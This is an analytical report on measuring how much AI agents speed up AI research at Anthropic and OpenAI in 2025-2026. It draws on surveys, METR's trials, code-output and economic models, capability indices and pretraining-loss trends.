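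In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with it as without any AI. The company expected the true increase to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

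The poll was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless. Taken literally, this is close to uplift on old tasks, the lowest of METR's three measures, so the gain in value would be even greater than fourfold. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys actually think of their current tasks, which would raise their answers. The poll's careful definition doesn't help much if people answer a quick poll from a general impression.

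Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April, in the model's safety documentation, without the wording of the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the number could mean very different things. For example, having every employee work four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many employees, as Brooks's objection to the person-month implies. The article guessed, with low confidence, that AI helped Anthropic about as much as making everyone work 1.55 times as fast.

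METR's most detailed criticism is of a related survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate research. The small sample is only a minor complaint in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but it limits what the survey can show, because even if all 16 people in a random sample say no, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly say yes.

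METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest probability was "<50%", so an employee who considered replacement almost impossible and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. The framing could also have influenced people, because the survey's title named the safety threshold at stake and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied a more capable model, but not the others. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

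Another way to estimate uplift at Anthropic avoids asking anyone. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the uplift U is then

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time once spent on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83.

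The estimated uplift hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers will spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies that AI has made coding extremely fast and freed a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would explain the increase. Over a wide range of assumptions between these extremes, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

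A bigger problem is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. Data from METR's first trial suggest that developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines with AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. After correcting for this and assuming AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, which some colleagues at METR disagree with. Estimates for the same company in the same half-year run from about 1.5 to 4.

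### The trials of 2025 and 2026

A randomized trial can measure AI's effect without asking people to imagine working without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

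The slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than the agents of 2026. Their mistaken belief that AI sped them up is still relevant. On a task that would take ten hours without AI, they thought they needed eight hours with it but needed 11.9, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

If people in the 2026 surveys made an error of the same size, the median value uplift of 2 in METR's survey would really be about 1.3, and Anthropic's 4 would be about 2.7. The error may have shrunk as people gained experience with agents, or grown because it is harder to imagine doing a task by hand after a year of not doing it.

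METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

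METR considers these results very weak evidence and thinks the true effect was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

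One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out a few such tasks can change a trial's result substantially. Suppose a developer has one of these tasks and eight others that each take five hours by hand and 4% less time with AI. All nine take 60 hours by hand and 40.4 hours with AI, a saving of 33%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 4%.

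In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, the average speed-up rises from about 6% to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favor a large effect. Adjustments like this can only use tasks that developers submitted, so they can't recover the effect on tasks that never entered the trial.

### Why parallel agents make trials harder

METR's trials measured how long each task took. That works when a person does one task at a time, but some developers in the second trial started an agent and worked on something else until it finished. They told METR they no longer knew how much time to report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this, along with the selection problems, as a reason the method has become unreliable.

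Time per task can be a misleading measure of speed-up when a developer runs several agents at once. In a hypothetical example, a developer needs two hours to do a task by hand. With agents, each task takes three hours from start to finish but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, and the developer runs four at once. Each task takes 50% longer when measured from start to finish, but is six times as fast when measured by the developer's attention. Over the three hours, the developer completes four tasks that would have taken eight hours by hand, an uplift of 2.67. Only this last figure describes the developer's output, and it can't be calculated from the time for any single task.

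Parallel work also contaminates the comparison group. A developer doing one task by hand while an agent works on another may stop to answer the agent's questions. The task done by hand then takes longer, which makes the speed-up from AI look larger than it is.

METR tried to avoid these problems by studying records of ordinary work. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), it used a language model to read 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff had run in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once per person, even if the person was using several sessions.

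The time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.7 running agents, including subagents, during active periods, while the others averaged about 1.1 to 1.6. Running more agents may have caused the higher savings, but a person who is unusually good at delegating would probably also run more agents.

METR regards these factors as soft upper limits on uplift. The language model's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand were usually higher than people's estimates. The method also misses time that people spend reading an agent's work without typing. Many of the tasks were optional. Of eight code changes that one employee reviewed, three and a half would not have happened without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. Savings on agent tasks also cover only part of the day. Someone who is four times as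 fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5.

### What a trial would need at a ratio of 3 or more

In an organization where agents run for three or more workdays per human workday, a trial has to assign people to conditions for weeks at a time, not task by task, so that they can run as many tasks in parallel as their condition allows. Assigning whole teams would be better still, because people working without agents benefit from shared code and tools that their colleagues' agents have built. METR has considered assigning developers instead of tasks, but warns that this makes an effect harder to detect and gives developers even more reason to refuse to take part.

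A laboratory could largely prevent refusals by making participation part of the job. Measuring the outcome would be harder. Time can't be the measure if every team works for the same month, so the trial would have to compare the value of what the teams produce. Reviewers who don't know which teams had agents could rate the results, and the laboratory would need to wait long enough for hidden faults to emerge. Every team would also need the same computing power for experiments, because otherwise teams with agents might fill the queue and slow down the others.

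Choosing the comparison group for a trial is difficult. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's article, had not written any code for about five months. If such people suddenly had to work without AI, they would be out of practice and would have to maintain code they didn't write. The trial would then measure how much losing AI slows them down, which may be much more than having it speeds them up.

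It may be more useful to limit some teams to one agent per person and let others run as many as they like. This would show what the additional agent-workdays contribute, which is the main thing missing from OpenAI's ratio, though it wouldn't measure uplift compared with no AI. Fewer people would also object to taking part.

Such a trial must be larger to detect a smaller effect. Suppose the value of a team's monthly output typically varies by half of its average. By a common statistical rule of thumb, detecting a 20% difference would take about 100 team-months in each group, which is probably too many for any laboratory. Detecting a doubling would take about four. If unlimited agents double what a team achieves, a laboratory could find out in a few months with a handful of teams.

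## Why more agent labor does not speed research in proportion

Until a laboratory runs such a trial, estimating research speed from OpenAI's ratio requires a model. In the simplest model, research speed is proportional to total human and agent labor. If an agent-workday is equal to a human workday, adding 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday would make research 4.1 times as fast as with people alone.

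But an agent-workday is probably not equal to a human one. The human-equivalent yield of 0.44 from the earlier example with two-hour runs lowers the total to 1 + 3.1 × 0.44, or 2.36. Most of the inputs to that yield were invented, so 2.36, like 4.1, is not an estimate for OpenAI. The calculations below use both totals, because the obstacles they describe would remain even if every agent were as good as a person.

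### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Two researchers on the same problem may have the same idea, or each spend a month ruling out the same approach. Economists represent such losses with an exponent, λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1. If research labor grows by a factor of m, the speed of research grows by a factor of m^λ. With λ = 0.4, 4.1 times the labor gives 1.76 times the speed, and 2.36 times the labor gives 1.41 times the speed.

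| Exponent λ | Speed with labor of 2.36 | Speed with labor of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 1.41 | 1.76 |
| 0.7 | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| 1 (no loss) | 2.36 | 4.1 |

The exponent also weakens the effect of later growth in the ratio. The October ratio of 5.7 is 84% higher than the August ratio, but with the same yield and λ = 0.4, the speed rises only 17%, from 1.41 to 1.65.

The value 0.4 is an illustration, and the data on AI research do not pin it down. The exponent comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In slightly rearranged form, it is

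g = L^λ ÷ A^δ

Here A is the level of algorithmic efficiency, g is its growth rate and L is research labor. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given level of capability takes less computing power to train. The exponent δ (delta) describes how much harder new improvements become as old ones accumulate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

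If growth is steady, L^λ and A^δ must rise at the same rate, so historical growth rates reveal only the ratio λ ÷ δ, the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. A return of 1 is equally consistent with λ and δ both being 0.4 or both being 0.8. Estimating λ and δ separately would require a sudden change in research effort and a good record of its effects. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) also allows for a loss from parallel work, but sets only an upper limit of 1 on the exponent.

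An exponent measured on people might not apply to agents. Copies of one model given the same question will probably try similar things, which would make λ lower for agents. However, agents are also often faster than people. When a task cannot be divided, ten people may be little better than one, but an agent that works ten times as fast finishes in a tenth of the time. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, which is equivalent to everyone working faster, from parallel uplift, which is equivalent to having more people. The loss from parallel work applies only to parallel uplift. A ratio of running times cannot separate the two, so 0.4 may well be too low for fast agents.

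### How long a speed-up lasts

The other exponent, δ, matters once research has sped up, because researchers then use up the easier improvements sooner. Suppose labor is the only input, the return to research is 1 and λ is 0.4. A laboratory suddenly gets 4.1 times as much labor, which then grows at the old rate. Its research at first goes 1.76 times as fast as before, but the speedup falls to about 1.38 times after one year and 1.22 times after two.

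Algorithms still end up permanently 4.1 times as efficient as they would have been, a lead of about 15 months if efficiency triples each year. With labor of 2.36, the lead is about nine months. The size of these leads does not depend on λ, which determines only how quickly the laboratory builds them up.

So a constant ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays, even a high one, would not keep speeding up research indefinitely. For research to keep speeding up, agent labor has to keep growing relative to human labor, or agents have to become more productive. Both seem to have happened at OpenAI between August and October, since the ratio rose and agents had been succeeding more often for months.

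### Amdahl's law

The calculations so far assume that agents help with all research work equally. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out the limits of speeding up only part of a process, in his case by adding processors to a computer. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose agents make half of a research project 4.1 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4.1, or 0.62, of the original time, so it goes 1.61 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed, because the other half would take as long as before.

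| Share of work that agents speed up | That share goes 2.36 times as fast | That share goes 4.1 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.61 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.86 | 2.53 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 3.13 | 10 |

The law also explains why researchers with good agents may still feel extremely busy, even though agents have made coding much faster. In the first example, the half of the work that agents don't speed up, such as planning, meetings and waiting for results, grows to 80% of the remaining time.

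Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in model training. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half of its computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one 4.1 times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.61 times as efficient, as in the example with researchers' time. AI could thus cause a burst of growth that stalls once the unimproved process accounts for most of the cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a processor at 50% efficiency, more agent labor can at most double that efficiency.

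Amdahl's law is somewhat pessimistic as a model of research, however, because it holds the mix of work fixed. A researcher who can code experiments more easily can run more of them and rely less on careful reasoning about which one to try. In METR's terms, the law gives the uplift on old tasks, which is lower than the uplift in value. How far people can change the mix is an empirical question, and Kwa's argument from code output is directly relevant to it.

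### Computing power as a second input

Even a laboratory with unlimited labor would need processors on which to test its ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested, according to Kwa, that the speed of research is roughly

(serial labor uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, the serial uplifts in the first table fall from 1.76 and 1.41 to 1.36 and 1.21. Under these assumptions, an agent-workday ratio of 3.1 speeds up research by roughly a fifth to a third.

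The exponents are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With an exponent of one third instead of 0.55, the speeds fall to 1.21 and 1.12.

Using both λ and the 0.55 may count the same obstacle twice. If an economist estimated λ from years in which new staff had to wait for processors, the estimated loss from parallel work would already include part of the compute shortage. Applying the 0.55 as well would make the result too low.

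Agents also use processors that experiments could use. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say what the share was. If agents took a tenth of the processors that experiments would otherwise have used, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would slow by about 5%, which would reduce a speed of 1.21 to 1.15.

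### Can labor substitute for computing power?

Greenblatt's formula makes a definite assumption about substitution. Each doubling of labor speeds up research by the same percentage, however scarce computing power becomes. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A value of 1 gives Greenblatt's formula, a lower value makes labor and computing power complements, and a higher value makes them substitutes. The general formula is

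F = (0.45 × K^ρ + 0.55 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where F is research effort, K is computing power and L is labor. The table keeps K at 1 and leaves out the loss from parallel work, so as to show the effect of σ alone.

| Elasticity σ | Labor of 2.36 | Labor of 4.1 | Labor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 2.17 | 12.6 |
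| 2.58 | 1.69 | 2.51 | 40.7 |

At the August ratio with a yield of 0.44, σ hardly matters unless substitution is close to impossible. With a hundred times the labor, it matters more than anything else, because research would go about twice or about 40 times as fast depending on σ. Most of the dispute over compute bottlenecks is about the second case, in which AI has taken over nearly all research labor.

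People who expect labor to substitute for processors argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose ideas more carefully and test them on small models first, then extrapolate. Their opponents reply that ideas that work on a small model often fail on a large one, so researchers eventually have to test them on large models too.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. With this approach, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

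They then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even as processors became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

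Twenty-seven observations are too few to distinguish between these specifications. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This especially undermines the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests how poor the data are.

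An elasticity of exactly zero is hard to believe because it would mean that a laboratory gains nothing from a programmer who finds a bug before an experiment starts. A value somewhat below 1 is more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only large models, researchers can't discover all of them through small experiments. But laboratories may have found such improvements because they were building ever larger models and looked for ways to improve those. With less computing power, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement.

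Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, with agents supplying the extra labor to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have the usual faults of survey data, but even those are not yet available.

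### Kwa's argument from code output

All these calculations start from labor and predict its effect. Kwa's July 2026 estimate for Anthropic instead works backward from the eightfold rise in code to an uplift of about 2.8.

That result barely depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. If the elasticity is 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times as fast and now takes 17% of researchers' time, which gives an uplift of 2.75. The uplift is 3.07 if the elasticity is 3, because coding is then only 4.2 times as fast but takes 95% of their time.

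This stability is partly luck, because the differences in coding speed and in time spent cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure was close to that.

The argument also counts against the strictest version of Amdahl's law. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half their time, code output could at most have doubled. It rose by more than that, so either researchers can change the mix considerably or they were writing a lot of code they didn't need.

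Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. People at METR generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also spend more time on code because agents have made it fun. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress. If they don't, the volume of code is weaker evidence of its value.

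Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks such problems could be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to updating so strongly on a single metric. Rush is also more suspicious of the denominator, which covers anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise even if nobody became more productive.

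Kwa replies that wordiness explains little of the growth in output per person from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and the newer models were not much wordier. This seems right, but it does not address the objection about code of little value, because agents that make coding easier every quarter would also produce more unnecessary code every quarter.

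In April, Anthropic said that AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa's figure is compatible with this because it measures researcher uplift rather than research speed. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa estimates that agents would have to automate more than 90% of coding to reach that uplift.

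Kwa's central uplift estimate of 2.5 is well above the 1.41 and 1.76 calculated from OpenAI's ratio. It describes a different company a few months earlier, but it helps test the assumptions. To give OpenAI the same uplift at a ratio of 3.1 and λ = 0.4, each agent-workday would have to replace 2.9 human workdays. If parallel work caused no loss, 0.48 human workdays would be enough, which is close to the yield in the example. An uplift of 2.5 is therefore believable if agents mostly make people faster, but much less so if they only act as extra colleagues.

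### Arguments for larger effects

The 3.1 already includes the hours agents work overnight, so those hours are not a reason to raise the estimates. But overnight work also removes delays. Suppose an experiment takes six hours, interpreting it takes one, and each result determines the next experiment. A researcher who works from nine to five can complete two rounds a day. An agent that interprets the results and starts the next experiment at any hour can complete 3.4, about 70% more.

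That gain depends on the agent's judgment, because a bad choice at ten in the evening wastes the night. The gain also requires free processors. If colleagues' jobs already fill the cluster at night, one project's extra experiments only delay another's, and the organization gains much less than 70%.

Agents could also relieve the compute shortage by checking code before a run starts and stopping runs that have clearly failed. If this gave a laboratory 1.5 times as many useful experiments from the same processors, the speed would rise by 20% under Greenblatt's formula, from 1.21 to 1.45. A model that treats computing power as fixed leaves out this substantial gain.

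Gains from cutting wasted runs are harder to repeat, though, because little waste remains once nearly all runs are useful. Better training algorithms also help less than one might expect. Whitfill and Wu point out that these algorithms make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion as the experiments, so the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to full scale stays the same.

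The pace of capability improvement is a more serious challenge to the low estimates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had recently improved about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Capabilities also come from larger training runs, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the labor uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a labor uplift of roughly 10, with great uncertainty.

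Working backwards from the acceleration to the labor uplift magnifies every error. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3. If better algorithms normally account for half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, the implied labor uplift is anywhere between 2.6, which agrees with Kwa, and 25, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

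Even in the middle of the range, the parallel labor required is far above what the ratio suggests. With λ = 0.4, matching a serial uplift of 10 would require more than 300 times as much parallel labor, and matching an uplift of 4 would require 32 times as much. Cotra accepts this implication and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the speed-up. If Cotra is right, agents' speed and quality matter far more than their running time, and the agent-workday ratio doesn't measure most of their effect on research.

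Agents may take over the bottleneck tasks. Under Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most 2-fold when people must do half of the work, and at most 20-fold when they must do 5%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements but assumes that the share only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage with each 1% improvement in the technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an acceleration if automation advances quickly enough.

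This has already happened with some tasks. Troubleshooting research infrastructure was a bottleneck at OpenAI, and agents turned out to be good at it. Judgment about what to research is harder to hand over to agents. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgment in the autumn, and the agents that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method did badly. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. This is evidence against treating the human share as fixed, though it doesn't prove that the bottleneck is disappearing, because choosing between options in a test is easier than running a research program.

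If agents speed up the research that produces better agents, each gain could also lead to further gains. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They found that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability scale that combines the results of many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

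Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, even if accurate, amounts to about 9% per point across those 16 points. A gain of a little over ninefold would have met the threshold. Cotra's tenfold estimate is for later and stronger models, so it may still fall short. Labor uplift also overstates the gain in research productivity. However, the return per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

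## Measured changes in research output and model progress

OpenAI also tracked what its researchers produced while the agent-workday ratio was rising. Its November report lists three research outputs: lines of code changed, experiments, and scores on OpenAI ECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index comes closest to measuring model progress, because code and experiments are only steps toward a better model.

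### Code and experiments

OpenAI reported in September that, by the summer of 2026, its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025.

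The growth in computing power makes it hard to tell how much agents increased the number of experiments. Suppose experiments per person rose 2.4-fold while computing power per person doubled. If researchers would have used the extra computing power to run twice as many experiments of the same size even without agents, then agents account for only the further 20% increase.

The count also doesn't account for experiment size. A researcher who replaces one big run with ten small ones runs ten times as many experiments but may use no more computing power. The August security rules could have raised the count this way, because they moved processors from Astra-class models to others.

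New experimenters could also distort the average in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 people run ten experiments each, and agents then help 50 colleagues who had never run any to run two each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, but the average per active experimenter falls from 10 to 7.3. If this happened at OpenAI, the recorded average understates the growth in experiments.

A more useful number would be how many experiments led to a change in one of OpenAI's core models. OpenAI describes such changes as the goal of the whole process but doesn't count them in its September report.

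Posts fell in one of OpenAI's main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and the company knew of no matching rise in other channels run by people. More experiments would normally produce more requests for help, so agents have probably saved time by removing some delays, though the drop doesn't show that the experiments were any better.

Lines of code are the weakest of the three outputs. OpenAI considers them easy to gather but hard to interpret, because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Anthropic similarly called the eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Kwa used to estimate uplift, "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", but still took it as a sign of acceleration.

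### The capability index and its delay

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the same set of scores, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. A company that builds its own version can include private benchmarks and unreleased models, but its scores are then not directly comparable with another company's.

Any such index lags behind research. METR (2026) noted when it proposed the expenditure horizon that progress of this kind becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities. If agents helped find a better training technique in October, when OpenAI's ratio averaged 5.7, researchers would still have had to test it at larger scale, train a model with it and evaluate that model. OpenAI's scores in the autumn of 2026 therefore mostly reflect research from months when the ratio was much lower.

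Public scores show no obvious effect so far. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist examined each company's best models on the ordinary ECI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models have improved at a roughly constant rate since then. On this reading, the trend did not visibly change as OpenAI's agents went from running for less time than its researchers worked to running several times as long.

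This is only weak evidence that agents don't matter. The data are sparse and noisy, and the delay alone could hide an effect. Sustaining a constant pace may also take more and more research as the easier improvements run out, in which case agents could be preventing a slowdown.

### Pretraining loss

A faster signal comes from pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is

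L = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If p is always 0.8, the loss is 0.22. A related measure, perplexity, is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2 and 1.25 in these cases. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record shows how well successive base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, predict internal OpenAI code that they have not seen. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

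Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, one would expect a slowdown instead. In the usual formula, part of the loss cannot be removed, and the rest shrinks by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computing power. If the removable part starts at 1.00 and each tenfold increase cuts it by 10%, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, with each drop smaller than the one before.

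More processors alone are unlikely to explain why loss began falling seven times faster. If OpenAI's effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grew tenfold a year from 2022 through 2025, it would have to grow at least ten-million-fold a year for loss to fall seven times faster along the same curve. Something else probably changed, such as the design of the models, the training data or the way loss responds to more computing power. The fall from 2022 through 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later fall look more dramatic.

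A sevenfold change on this test doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast or that models gained abilities seven times as quickly, because the result also depends on the choice of test text. If OpenAI began to train its models on more code that resembles its own, loss on that code would fall faster than loss on other text. If the test includes recent code, which agents increasingly write, the code itself may have become easier to predict.

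The timing doesn't show that agents caused the change, and it is some evidence against a simple link with the ratio. The faster fall began in early 2026, but total agent runtime at OpenAI stayed below human labor until June. Research also has to come before the training run that benefits from it, so much of the work behind the first improvements must date from 2025, when OpenAI's researchers used agents far less.

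Better pretraining could also raise the ratio, because it produces better models and therefore better agents, and researchers give better agents more work. A third possibility is that new processors or a larger budget allowed both more agents and better training runs. Any of the three would make the two series rise together in 2026.

Agents may still have contributed to the later part of the fall, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping to pretrain GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI wrote in November that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it expects the largest effect to come later.

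### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of AI's effect on model progress is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work.

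METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

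The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). The current trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15.

The estimate depends on how the scores are analyzed. Using other reasonable methods, METR found factors between 1.1 and 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

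The safety documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and Mowshowitz says the estimate rose to 1.9 because recent internal models were added. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. These estimates are fairly close, but they draw on overlapping data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

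Benchmarks become less reliable as models solve nearly all of their questions. The statistical models typically used for such an index give more weight to an improvement from 98% to 99% than to one from 50% to 60%, so at high accuracy a few mislabeled questions can noticeably shift a model's score. METR listed this saturation among the weaknesses of its estimate, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow.

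### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 for the total increase in pace, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 or 2.6 times that level.

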